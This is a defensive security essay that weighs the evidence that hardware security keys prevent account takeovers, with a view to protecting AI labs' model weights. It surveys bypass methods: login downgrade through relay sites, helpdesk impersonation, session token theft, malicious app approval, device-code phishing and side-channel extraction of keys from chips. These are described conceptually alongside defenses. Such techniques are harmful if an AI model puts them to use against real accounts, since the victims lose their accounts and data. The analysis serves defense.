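The best-known evidence is one sentence from an unnamed Google spokesperson, who told KrebsOnSecurity on 23 July 2018 that the company had seen "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it introduced the keys. The spokesperson gave no figure for attempted attacks or for takeovers before the keys were introduced. The statement is still some evidence that the keys worked, because attackers have every reason to target Google's employees. But it supports a narrower claim than others have since drawn from it.

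### What "reported or confirmed" leaves out

Presumably a takeover is "reported" if somebody tells Google's security team about it, and "confirmed" if the team investigates and agrees, so a takeover that nobody notices would be neither. A spy who quietly reads documents for months is more likely to go unnoticed than a criminal who sends spam or steals money from an account, and is also a greater threat to an AI lab.

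The spokesperson also didn't define "account takeover". A stolen password alone wouldn't count. Sophos News (2018) pointed out that phishers could have captured employees' credentials but failed to get past the key. Session riding, in which malware acts through a login the employee has already completed, is harder to classify. Google might record it as a malware infection rather than a takeover.

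KrebsOnSecurity's own opening sentence differs from the quotation in reporting that nobody had "successfully phished" any of Google's 85,000 employees on a work account since early 2017. In TechBeacon's *Google claims to validate U2F internally. Is phishing's end near?*, a roundup of reactions, Joseph Steinberg asked whether Google had really said that, or whether phishers had fooled people without taking over their accounts. The second reading fits the quotation better.

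Later versions of the claim are even looser. The FIDO Alliance, which promotes the standard behind the keys, writes that there has been no "successful phishing attack" on Google's employees since the company required them. Yubico, which sells the keys, keeps the word "confirmed" but drops "reported". Both organizations have an interest in the result, and so did Google. It announced its own Titan Security Key a few days after the statement, and The Register's *Cache of the Titans* (2018) suggested that the launch might explain why the company had been keen to boast. The launch helps explain why Google issued a slogan without supporting data, though it doesn't make the statement false.

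Google's statements since then add little evidence. *Titan Security Keys are now available in Canada, France, Japan* (Brand, 2019) lists protection against phishing as one of the main reasons Google requires the keys, but it doesn't update the count. Google's 2024 remark that it hadn't seriously worried about password phishing in nearly a decade covers a longer period but is vaguer. The FIDO Alliance's page mentions events from 2023 but still gives the figure of 85,000 employees, so it probably repeats the 2018 claim. That claim can't be extended to every later attack, because voice phishing, which is social engineering by phone, led to a breach at Google in 2025.

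### The missing comparison

We can't tell how much the keys helped without knowing how often attackers took over employees' accounts when Google still used one-time codes. If the old rate was one takeover every two years, Google would have had a 47% chance of seeing none in the 18 months before the statement, even if the keys had done nothing. If the old rate was ten a year, that chance would be about one in three million. The spokesperson gave no indication of the old rate, so the absence of takeovers could be very strong evidence that the keys worked or almost none.

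Lang and colleagues, the engineers who designed the keys, were more careful than the spokesperson. They wrote in 2016 that the benefits were difficult to quantify because better security shows up only in "what did not happen".

Other defenses also changed while Google was introducing the keys. BeyondCorp, for example, checked the employee's laptop as well as the login. The spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that Google decided when to ask for a key based on the application's sensitivity and the user's risk at that moment, so some system was also scoring risk. On ordinary Google accounts in 2018, a similar system stopped 92% of the hijackings that began with phishing, mostly without security keys.

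Account recovery procedures matter too. In TechBeacon's roundup, Christopher Schmidt said that when someone loses their keys, a helpdesk worker checks their badge face to face and looks up their photo in the employee database. He knew of no way to recover an account remotely. If this describes Google's practice, the helpdesk deserves part of the credit for the clean record. A company that bought the same keys but reset accounts over the phone would have no reason to expect the same result.

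### What a count of zero can rule out

Even if Google would have noticed every takeover, a count of zero doesn't mean that the risk was zero. Suppose that takeovers happen independently and at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per employee per year. The chance of seeing none in $N$ person-years is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

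$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. KrebsOnSecurity's dates span about a year and a half, and 85,000 employees over that time make 127,500 person-years, though the true total is a little lower because Google was still growing. Dividing 3 by 127,500 gives an upper bound of about 2.4 takeovers per 100,000 person-years.

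At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would suffer one takeover every eight or nine years on average, and would have a 44% chance of at least one within five years. The real rate could be far lower, since this is the highest rate consistent with the record. Even this upper bound would be excellent for most companies, but it is less comforting for a lab, because the takeover of a single account with access to the model weights could cause a permanent loss.

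The start date makes a modest difference. According to Google, the rollout finished in 2015. Adding 2016, when at least 50,000 employees had keys, brings the total to about 177,500 person-years and lowers the bound to 1.7 per 100,000. The lab could then expect at most one takeover in about 12 years.

The share of takeovers that Google detected matters more. If Google noticed only half of them, the bound doubles, and the lab might suffer one about every four years. If Google noticed one in ten, the lab might suffer one about every ten months. The spokesperson's sentence includes no information about the detection rate.

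Counting in person-years is also a problem because phishers often send the same message to dozens of employees within minutes, so the outcomes aren't independent. It may make more sense to count campaigns. If, for example, Google faced 20 serious campaigns in the period and all of them failed, the same reasoning would allow a success rate of up to 14% per campaign. Nobody outside Google knows how many campaigns there were, but the number is surely much smaller than the 127,500 person-years, which makes the evidence correspondingly weaker.

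### Attackers can change their targets and methods

The calculation measures how often attackers succeeded against Google during those months, which depends on both how well the keys worked and how hard attackers tried. A criminal who wants money can give up on a company with security keys and phish one without them, so Google's record may be perfect partly because attackers went elsewhere. A lab can't count on this, because someone who wants the weights of a particular model has only one company to steal them from and has a reason to keep trying. If attackers made ten times as many equally good attempts per employee against the lab as they made against Google, the upper bound for the lab would rise tenfold, to more than one takeover a year.

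Attackers can also keep the same target and change their method. A reader of KrebsOnSecurity objected that the keys just push attackers from phishing to malware or other ways around the login, and that Google doesn't disclose what happens in those attacks. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, agreed that the keys don't stop every kind of attack but asked whether that made them not worth using. The keys are worth using, but the reader is right about the evidence, because a company could have no phished logins and still have as many intrusions as before, and no one could tell from the spokesperson's sentence.

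### Google's study of login challenges

Better data come from Google's consumer accounts. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined the extra proof of identity that Google demands when a login looks suspicious. Five of the seven researchers worked at Google and two at New York University, so the study is only partly independent. But it compares security keys with other methods against real attackers.

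The researchers started with accounts that Google already knew attackers had targeted, then searched login records from February to May 2018 for the attackers' attempts. For bots, which try leaked or guessed passwords automatically, they sampled 300,000 attempts. For phishing, they took 400,000 accounts whose working passwords phishers had stolen. Only about a fifth of these accounts had any later login activity. The researchers grouped logins that seemed to come from the same attacker's tools, which gave them 81,450 suspected hijacking sessions. They checked 100 of these by hand, and all were genuine hijacking sessions. Google had issued 50,867 challenges to these phishers.

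The targeted attacks were far fewer, with 453 challenges across 214 accounts. *New research*, a Google blog post about the results (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), describes "hack for hire" groups that charge about $750 to break into one account. These groups pose as relatives, colleagues, officials or Google, and may persist for more than a month. Some build fake pages that check the victim's password in real time and then ask for the code sent by text message. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that one user in a million faces this level of risk.

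In the study, the prevention rate is the share of challenges the attacker did not pass. The table gives the main results, with 95% error margins in percentage points.

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | too few cases |
| Code by text message | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | too few cases |
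| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | blocked 2 of 2 |

The margins of error for security keys are wide because so few of the attacked accounts used them. Doerfler and colleagues don't state the number, but the margins in their table fit a standard formula, $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of challenges. A margin of 28 points implies about 12 phishing attempts against security keys, out of more than 50,000 in the study. If all 12 failed, that would still be consistent with a true phishing success rate of up to 22%. If the keys had been no better than text-message codes, which phishers beat 4% of the time, there would still have been a 61% chance that all 12 attempts failed.

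The evidence on targeted attacks is thinner. Thomas and Moscicki write that "zero users that exclusively use security keys" fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. But Doerfler and colleagues report only two targeted attacks on accounts with security keys, both of which the keys stopped. Text-message codes would have had about a 58% chance of stopping both. Doerfler and colleagues conclude that keys provide "the only 100% guarantee" against remote password theft. Their data can't support a guarantee, although the way the keys work gives good reason to expect a very high success rate.

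The definition of prevention also makes every method look a little better than it is. If an attacker skipped a challenge to try a different one, the researchers counted the skipped challenge as a success for the defense. Attackers skipped a quarter of the phishing challenges that asked for a security key, which would be three out of 12. Some of them may have got in another way, so the study doesn't measure how safe an account is when it accepts both a key and something weaker. Many accounts have a weaker option for practical reasons. Among legitimate users with two-step login, only 67% of security key requests ended in a successful login. Nearly all the failures came from people who skipped the request or gave up, probably because they didn't have the key with them.

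When Google announced passkeys for businesses in 2023, it cited its research as showing that security keys protect better than text-message or app codes against bots, bulk phishing and targeted attacks. If Google meant this study, it was wrong about bots, because the keys and both kinds of code blocked every bot in the sample.

The study does show that codes often fail against determined attackers. Hired attackers got past about a quarter of the text-message challenges, and even bulk phishers got past one in 25. Doerfler and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Siadati and colleagues talked half of their participants into handing over a code. A clearer warning in the text message cut this to 8%. These figures partly supply the comparison that Google's spokesperson left out, though they describe the general public and not Google's staff. A company that relies on codes and faces determined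 phishers will probably lose accounts.

### The same attackers at Twilio and Cloudflare

In the summer of 2022, one group of attackers hit more than 130 organizations with much the same trick, according to SecurityWeek. Two of the targets, Twilio and Cloudflare, published detailed reports. The attackers took over employee accounts at Twilio, whose software sends texts and calls for other businesses, but not at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and sells security services.

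Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of text messages sent to current and former employees in mid-July. The senders posed as the IT department and claimed, for example, that a password had expired. The links led to copies of the company's login page at addresses such as twilio-okta.com (Okta sells single sign-on to both companies). Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools and reach data belonging to 209 of Twilio's 270,000 customers. The attackers also got into the accounts of 93 people who used Authy, Twilio's app for one-time codes, and registered extra devices there. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers in its systems on 9 August.

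Twilio reports that its attackers used similar methods against other companies, where they collected one-time codes through fake login pages, but it doesn't specify which second factor its own employees were using. After the attack, Twilio gave every employee a FIDO2 key.

At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received text messages within one minute on 20 July, some on personal phones. The attackers also wrote to employees' relatives. They had registered the address cloudflare-okta.com less than 40 minutes before the messages went out, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to have caught it. According to Cloudflare (2022), the fake page immediately sent each captured password to the attackers through the messaging app Telegram and then asked for a one-time code. Three employees typed in their passwords. The attackers tried these on the real login page, but Cloudflare required a security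 key for every application and did not use one-time codes. Its logs contain login attempts that had the correct password but failed at the security key check.

These logs are better evidence than Google's statement because they show attackers reaching the security key check and failing there. Three passwords are a tiny sample, but the cause of each failure is known. The attackers had everything they would have needed to log in to a company that used codes, but they couldn't produce the signature that Cloudflare's server required.

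Cloudflare had other defenses besides the keys, so comparing it with Twilio doesn't isolate the keys' effect. Employees reported the messages within a minute. Within two minutes the security team had confirmed that company devices could no longer open the fake page, and the hosting provider removed it about half an hour later. A slower company might have lost more than three passwords. But Cloudflare didn't finish resetting the stolen passwords until 47 minutes after the first messages arrived. Without the keys, the attackers would have had a good chance of getting in during that time, even against a fast and well-trained team.

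The keys didn't cover the whole attack either. Anyone who got past the request for a code would have started a download that included AnyDesk, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Nobody at Cloudflare got that far. Cloudflare believes its security software would have blocked the installation, but this wasn't tested. If the program had run, the attackers could have worked through an employee's computer after a valid login.

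Both accounts come from companies with reputations to protect, and Cloudflare's also advertises several of its products. A company that repels an attack has more reason to write about it than one that used security keys and was hacked anyway. The fairest test would compare how all of the 130 or so targets fared by the login method they required, and two case studies can't replace it. Cloudflare says that, "like Google", it has seen no successful phishing attacks since it introduced the keys. This claim has the same weakness as Google's, because it covers only what the company noticed.

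### Phishing at login, or takeovers in general?

The evidence supports the claim that security keys stop attackers from logging in with phished passwords and codes, provided that the account accepts no weaker login method. The main reason to believe this is the keys' design. Cloudflare's logs show the design working under attack, and the 2019 study shows how often the alternatives fail. Google's clean record is consistent with the claim but adds less support than its fame suggests.

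The evidence that security keys stop account takeovers in general is much weaker. Neither the 2019 study nor the Cloudflare case tested attacks in which someone steals a session token or controls an employee's laptop. Google's statement might cover such attacks, but that depends on what the company counts as a takeover and how many takeovers it would detect.

A lab could collect better evidence than Google published. A login attempt that has the correct password but fails at the security key may mean that someone stole the password. Cloudflare searched its logs for these attempts to find out whose passwords the attackers had. A lab that kept a running count of them, excluding employees' own mistakes, would know roughly how many attacks its keys had stopped. If it also counted stolen sessions and malware infections separately, it could tell whether attackers had given up or only changed their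 method.

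## How do attackers get in when security keys are required?

In most of the attacks below, the security key works as designed, and the attacker gets in because the company accepts something weaker than the key or because an employee who has logged in properly hands over access. The exceptions are the attacks on the chip, which break the key itself.

### Pushing the user to a weaker login

Many companies keep a weaker fallback for logging in or recovering an account without the security key. An employee who leaves the key at home might type a code from a phone app instead. An attacker can exploit this with a relay site, a fake login page that passes codes on to the real one. The attacker only has to claim on the page that the key isn't working and ask for a code. Origin binding doesn't prevent this because the fallback login doesn't require a signature from the key.

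In August 2025, the security company Proofpoint demonstrated a version of this against Microsoft accounts. Its test site made the victim's browser appear unable to use a key, so Microsoft's login page offered other ways to sign in. Proofpoint had not seen criminals do this.

Attackers often phone the employee. Microsoft (2026) has tracked intrusions since May 2026 that begin with a call or text to an employee's personal phone. The caller pretends to be from the IT helpdesk and says the employee must update a passkey or login setting immediately. In one case that appears to have involved a relay site, the attackers passed the second login check within a minute, using a method vulnerable to phishing. They had opened the victim's account security pages by the fourth minute and begun requesting company documents by the eleventh. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the victim also had a security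 key, but a key wouldn't have helped if the account still accepted the weaker method.

Once inside, these attackers also add their own fallback by registering a phone number or code-generating app that they control, so they can pass later checks without the victim. In one log Microsoft published, the new code-generating app appears three minutes after the victim's own app last approved a login.

The callers' story is believable because real IT departments are making the same request. In *Can passkeys be phished?*, Pomaranski of the security company ThreatLocker writes that Microsoft planned to make passkeys the default for business logins on 1 September 2026. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* adds that since May, administrators have been able to prompt employees to register passkeys, and that some of these prompts are on by default.

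The defense is to remove every weaker login method from the account and require anyone adding a new key to use an existing one on a company-managed computer. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login covers 99.6% of users and devices inside the company. At the same coverage, a lab with 5,000 employees would still have about 20 accounts without it, and should make sure none of them can reach anything important. Without fallbacks, someone who forgets a key can't work until they get a spare, and the lab has to replace or isolate software that doesn't support keys.

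### Persuading the helpdesk

If an employee loses every key, somebody has to restore their access. An attacker can pose as such an employee and ask the helpdesk to reset the account or register a new device. Origin binding doesn't prevent this either, because the attacker's new key is registered for the correct web address and signs for it normally.

Okta warned customers in August 2023 that callers were asking helpdesks to reset every second factor on administrators' accounts. Intrusions at two American casino companies became public the following month. Caesars Entertainment told investors that attackers had used social engineering against an outsourced IT support vendor and copied its loyalty program database. The attack on MGM Resorts disrupted hotels and casinos for days, and the company estimated the cost at about $100 million. Press reports traced the MGM break-in to a helpdesk call,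 relying mainly on people who claimed to speak for the attackers.

British retailers had similar trouble in 2025. The chairman of Marks & Spencer, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that attackers got in that April through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Attackers also hit the Co-op that month and stole the personal data of 6.5 million members.

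It isn't clear that any of these companies required security keys, so the cases aren't evidence that attackers got past the keys. They do show how much damage an attacker can do by deceiving a support worker, and companies that require keys still have support workers. Outsourcing support makes the problem worse, because the person who answers the phone has probably never met the employee they are supposed to recognize.

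A lab can make account recovery rare by giving everyone two keys on the first day and having them keep the spare somewhere else. An employee who loses both can go to an office for a badge and photo check. For employees who live far away, the lab could require a support worker to call their manager on a number from the company directory, the manager to confirm their identity on video, and a second support worker to approve the reset. The lab could then block the account from sensitive systems for a day to give the real employee time to object.

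Microsoft now sells an automated alternative that checks a government ID and compares it with the user's face. This is much harder to fool than security questions, which Microsoft will stop accepting for business password resets in January 2027. But an outside identity company makes the decision, and a lab that expects state attackers should assume they can obtain convincing fake documents.

Strict recovery is inconvenient, but it probably takes little working time overall. If 2% of a 5,000-person lab lost all their keys each year and each lost a day of work, the lab would lose 100 working days, or about half of one employee's year. The social pressure is harder to handle, because support workers have to refuse a senior executive who is locked out before an important meeting. Microsoft also recommends an alert for every helpdesk reset, so that somebody else can notice a mistake.

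### Stealing the session after login

A thief who copies a session token skips the login, and with it the only moment when the key checks the web address.

Cloudflare had a very strict rule requiring security keys, which stopped phishers in 2022, but attackers got around it the next year with a stolen session token. In October 2023, they broke into the customer support system at Okta, which ran Cloudflare's single sign-on. Customers had uploaded browser recordings there to help Okta diagnose faults, and some recordings contained live session tokens. The attackers used one to enter Cloudflare's Okta system and compromise two employee accounts, without any employee visiting a fake page. Cloudflare reported that it contained them before they reached customer data.

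More often, thieves get tokens by tricking people into installing malware. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) describes fake downloads and setup guides for ChatGPT and Claude that steal passwords and browser session data. ANY.RUN, a malware analysis company, found them while studying 1,258 user-submitted samples.

The newest defense ties the session to the computer. Chrome's version is called Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), and Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain how it works:

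1. When a user logs in to a website that supports DBSC, Chrome creates a new pair of keys for the session. The private key stays in the computer's security chip.
2. Chrome sends the public key to the website, which gives the browser a cookie that expires soon.
3. When the cookie is about to expire, the website asks Chrome to prove that it still has the private key.
4. Chrome proves it with the chip's help, and the website issues another short-lived cookie.

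Ackerman and colleagues accept that software alone can't stop malware from copying cookies, so they try to make the copies useless. A thief who copies the cookie can't renew it on another computer. This is a change from 2018, when Chrome's developers dropped Token Binding.

DBSC is still new. Ackerman and colleagues announced its general release on Windows with Chrome 146 in April 2026, although Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* gives the version as 145. Support for macOS was due in a later release. Google turned DBSC on by default in May for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Other websites have to add support themselves. Okta and other companies have tested it, but a lab can't assume that its vendors use it. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant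 reduction" in theft of protected sessions but don't give a number.

DBSC does not yet fully cover single sign-on. The login service may tie its own session to the laptop, but each application the employee opens through it issues another token, and Google is still working on tying those tokens to the same device. DBSC also doesn't stop session riding on the victim's own computer. It doesn't help when a relay site succeeds either, because the attacker's machine performs the login and the website ties the session to that machine.

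To use DBSC, a lab mainly has to add it to its internal tools and give everyone a computer with a suitable chip. Until then, the lab can shorten sessions and refuse requests from computers it doesn't manage. Shorter sessions mean more logins, but each one takes only a few seconds with a security key.

### Malicious apps and the 2025 breach at Google

Many online services let an employee connect another app to their account, such as a calendar tool that reads email. The service gives the app its own access token, so an attacker who gets an employee to approve a malicious app never has to log in as that employee. The security key doesn't prevent this because the approval happens on the real website, where the key works as normal.

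Callers probably got into one of Google's own systems this way. Google used Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records, to store contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. On 4 June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* warned other companies about a wave of phone calls aimed at Salesforce users. An update on 5 August disclosed that similar activity had affected one of Google's Salesforce systems in June.

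Google's name for the group behind the calls is UNC6040. The FBI says the group's attacks began in October 2024 and that callers posed as IT support staff dealing with company-wide connectivity problems. In a version Google found to be common, the caller guided an employee to Salesforce's real page for connecting apps. There the employee entered a code that linked the company's records to the attackers' copy of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving data in bulk. Some attackers named their copy "My Ticket Portal" to fit the IT support story. The app could then copy whatever the employee had permission to export.

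Google says the attackers retrieved data from it during a small window of time before it cut off their access. They took business names, contact details and similar information, which Google describes as basic and largely public. By 8 August, Google had finished notifying the people affected. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that victims of these thefts received demands, sometimes months later, to pay in bitcoin within 72 hours.

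UNC6040 phoned people and persuaded them to approve an app, which security keys don't prevent. It also ran a fake Okta login page and asked people for passwords and one-time codes. Keys would have stopped this second method if the account accepted nothing weaker. Google doesn't specify which method worked, whether the person tricked was an employee or a contractor, or how that person logged in to Salesforce. App approval is more likely, since it was the group's usual method and Google's whole workforce had keys.

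The breach therefore doesn't refute Google's 2018 claim of no account takeovers, and it might not count as a takeover. The damage was limited because the system held unimportant data and somebody noticed the breach quickly. It would have been much more serious if the same phone call had gone to an employee who could connect apps to a lab's code or research documents.

A Salesforce spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that nothing indicated a vulnerability in the company's service and that such calls exploit gaps in users' "cybersecurity awareness". Google agreed that the attackers had exploited no flaw in Salesforce. But if any employee can connect an unknown app to a company database, the company is relying on every employee to recognize a convincing scam call.

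A safer rule lets only a few administrators approve apps, from a list that the security team has checked. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends this, along with limits on who can export data in bulk and which networks apps can connect from. Fast monitoring also helps. Another company noticed the attackers and revoked their access after they had taken only about 10% of the data. Reviewing apps delays researchers who want to try a new tool, and if reviews take weeks, some will copy their work into the tool by hand.

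### Device codes and the fake AI invitations

Televisions and conference room screens often have no keyboard for typing a password, so Microsoft and others let the device display a short code instead. The user logs in on a phone or laptop and enters the code there. The service then grants access to the device that requested the code.

An attacker can request a code too, and persuade someone else to enter it. The victim visits Microsoft's real page and signs in with a real security key. Origin binding doesn't block the sign-in because the address is correct, and Microsoft sends the resulting access token to the attacker.

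A campaign in the fall of 2026 combined this trick with a relay site. The browser security company Push Security blocked visits to the campaign's pages in late October and reported on them on 5 November. According to Digital Matters' *Device Code Phishing* (2026), the pages advertised an "OpenAI Academy" livestream, a private SpaceX briefing, and an Anthropic event at an Amazon Web Services conference. They promised visitors who registered with a work account three months of ChatGPT Pro, or a choice between access to SpaceX's Grok Heavy and a share in the company. These lures target people who want AI products rather than the staff of AI labs.

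TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* also describes how the next step depended on which button the visitor clicked. "Continue with Google" led to a relay site run with VoidProxy, a rented phishing kit. The site passed the victim's password and second factor to Google and kept the session cookie. A security key would have stopped this because the browser was at the relay site's address instead of Google's.

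When a victim chose "Continue with Microsoft", the attackers used another kit, Kali365, to obtain a device code. The victim entered the code on Microsoft's real page, and the attackers received a token whether or not the victim had used a key. The phishing page then sent the victim to a VoidProxy copy of Microsoft's login to collect the password and a session cookie. A key would not have signed there, but the attackers already had access.

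Push Security found that the operator changed web addresses every few weeks, so blocking known addresses helps only briefly. Companies can turn off device-code login instead. Digital Matters quotes Microsoft's documentation, which describes the method as rarely used by customers and "frequently used by attackers". It suggests first running the block in a test mode that reports who would lose access. In a warning about Kali365, the FBI (2026) advises companies that can't block device codes completely to exempt emergency accounts, so that a mistake doesn't lock everyone out.

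This is one of the easiest defenses here to adopt. A lab might have to find another way to log in meeting room screens and some command-line tools on servers without a browser. It could make exceptions for those, limited to accounts that can't reach anything sensitive.

### Extracting the secret from the chip

The attacks described so far leave the private key inside the device. NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, extracted it in two studies. A thief with the private key can sign for the correct web address from any computer, so origin binding gives no protection.

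Both studies exploited the way the keys sign. In the usual method, called ECDSA, the device picks a new secret number $k$ for every signature and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r\,d) \bmod n$$

where $d$ is the private key, $h$ is the hash of the message, $n$ is a fixed public number, and $r$ is a number derived from $k$ that forms part of the signature. Everything except $k$ and $d$ is available to whoever requested the signature. If an attacker learns $k$ for a single signature, the private key follows by rearranging the equation:

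$$d = r^{-1}(s\,k - h) \bmod n$$

The chip never reveals $k$ directly, but it gives off faint electromagnetic signals while it calculates, and these can carry hints.

Lomné and Roche published the first attack, *A Side Journey to Titan*, in January 2021. They recovered a private key from the NXP chip in Google's Titan Security Key. Each signature leaked a little about $k$, so they had to record about 6,000 of them. An attacker would need the device for roughly ten hours, including the time to open it. They would also need considerable expertise, custom software and about $12,000 of equipment.

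Roche's *EUCLEAK*, published in September 2024, found a worse leak in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon. The time the library took to compute $k^{-1}$ depended on the secret value. The attack required a few minutes of recording, about a day of calculation elsewhere, and equipment that cost about $11,000. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications. It affected keys in Yubico's popular YubiKey 5 series with firmware older than version 5.7, which owners can't update.

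Both attacks are laboratory demonstrations, with no known use against real victims. A thief would need the account password or the key's PIN if the login requires one. The thief would also have to open the case, record the signals, put the key back together and return it before the owner misses it. If the owner notices, the company can cancel the key, which makes the copy useless.

For most companies, the sensible response is to require employees to report lost keys immediately. A lab that worries about spies should also replace vulnerable key models, which costs about as much as the first set of keys. It could also investigate signature counters that don't match and tell traveling employees not to leave their keys in hotel rooms.

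### Do keys only move attackers elsewhere?

Security keys may do little more than redirect attackers to the many other methods available. How much that matters depends on how difficult those methods are.

| Method | Work for each victim | How easily it scales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | Send an automated email | Billions of emails |
| Weaker login through a relay site | Send an email or make a call | Almost as easily as phishing, where fallbacks exist |
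| Helpdesk deception | Research an employee and talk to support staff | One conversation at a time |
| Session theft | Get malware onto a computer | Many computers at once; criminals also trade the tokens |
| Malicious app | Usually a live call | One call at a time, then automated copying |
| Device code | Send an invitation or make a call | Almost as easily as phishing, where device codes work |
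| Chip extraction | Take, open and return a physical key | One person at a time |

Malicious calls are still rare compared with phishing emails. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) counted about 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026. Malicious calls on Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, reached only about 10,000 a week at the end of June. Even at that rate all quarter, there would have been about 130,000 calls, or one for every 58,000 emails. This comparison leaves out calls to ordinary phones, including those in the passkey scam, so the real number of emails per call is lower. A call is also far more persuasive than an average email.

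Malicious calls are becoming more common, and device-code phishing is becoming easier. Malicious Teams calls rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, and attackers can now automate some of the conversation. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners* (2026) describes AI voice agents that pose as Apple support and ask theft victims for passcodes and live login codes. Biometric Update's *FBI warning on Kali365 phishing kit exposes limits of weaker authentication* reports that kits sold through channels such as Telegram let less-skilled criminals run device-code phishing, which Microsoft considered smaller than other kinds of phishing early in 2026.

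A company that requires security keys has already dealt with most password attacks, so the attacks that still threaten it come mainly from other methods, even though these are a small share of all attempts. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* reports that more than 97% of the identity attacks in Microsoft's 2025 data were attacks on passwords. SOCRadar, a security company, puts token theft, relay sites, malicious apps and attacks on second-factor systems together at under 3%. Both figures count attempts rather than successes. A bot can guess thousands of passwords in the time a person takes to make one call, and nearly all of the guesses fail.

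The objection is therefore wrong about attackers who want any victim they can get, because keys take away their easiest method. It is stronger when a company leaves device codes and weaker logins available, because attackers can switch to those with little extra effort. Both are fairly easy to turn off. A company that already has keys should spend its next money on defenses against helpdesk calls, malicious apps and malware, which take more work to stop.

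An attacker who wants a particular model's weights won't be deterred by the price of a phone call, or even by $12,000 of laboratory equipment, which is tiny next to the cost of training a model. Against such an attacker, the lab has to close the other ways in, not just make them more expensive, or make sure that a single deceived employee can't reach the weights.

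## Who tries to get into AI labs through their people?

Security keys protect a lab against outsiders who trick an employee into giving up a login. They do little against people the lab has given access, such as employees and contractors. The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by an engineer at Google, which already required keys.

The public record is short and probably incomplete, because labs don't always announce break-ins.

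### Outsiders who deceive staff

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed upcoming technology, and took details of how the company designed its AI. The hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models' code or user data. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* relays a New York Times report on the breach from the following year. According to the article, OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. The company believed the hacker acted alone and had no ties to a foreign power.

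The breach may not have involved social engineering, since Digital Trends doesn't report how the hacker got in. A required security key would have stopped someone with a phished password, but not someone with a stolen session token or a software exploit. Either way, access to a forum like this could help an outsider deceive employees later, because it shows who works on what and how colleagues write to each other.

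In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign by a Chinese-speaking group against fewer than ten people, all tied to one leading American AI organization. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that the group sent an AI-themed message from a free email account to try to install a trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. Proofpoint didn't name the organization, but OpenAI reported phishing against its own employees that year, so the two reports may describe the same campaign.

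A security key wouldn't have stopped the trojan, because opening a file doesn't involve a login. The lab would have had to rely on filtering the email, blocking unapproved programs or noticing the infection.

Proofpoint described another campaign on 1 October 2026, by a group it calls TA419 and links to China based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). In February the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. Those emails invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or help with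 a Senate report on export controls.

*China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a campaign to get into policy researchers' cloud accounts. The first emails asked for expert help, a request these researchers get all the time. Later messages carried malware or tried to get the target's password. Requiring a hardware security key would have blocked the password attacks, provided the account accepted no weaker login method, but not the malware.

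The attackers used Anthropic's name but didn't need access to its systems, so giving Anthropic's employees security keys couldn't have prevented this. Fewer than ten people received the emails, and Proofpoint thought the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than steal technology. But the same approach would work on a lab's researchers, who also get requests from strangers at think tanks. A lab could keep the confidential drafts it shares with outside experts on its own system and require a security key to open them, so that a stolen email password wouldn't be enough.

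Criminals use the labs' names against the general public too. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude in phishing emails, malicious advertisements and manipulated search results. The campaigns didn't involve a breach of the AI services.

### How much does a more convincing message help?

Attackers can use AI to write their messages and imitate a colleague's voice. How much this helps them depends partly on how many people they target. When attackers sent fake text messages to at least 76 Cloudflare employees in 2022, three (about 4%) typed in their passwords. If each recipient independently has a 4% chance of being fooled, 76 messages have a 95% chance of fooling at least one person. If AI doubled the rate to 8%, that chance would rise only to 99.8%.

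A phisher with many targets therefore gains little from better writing, although AI could still make each message cheaper. Someone who has to persuade one particular helpdesk worker gains much more, because doubling the success rate doubles the chance of persuading that worker.

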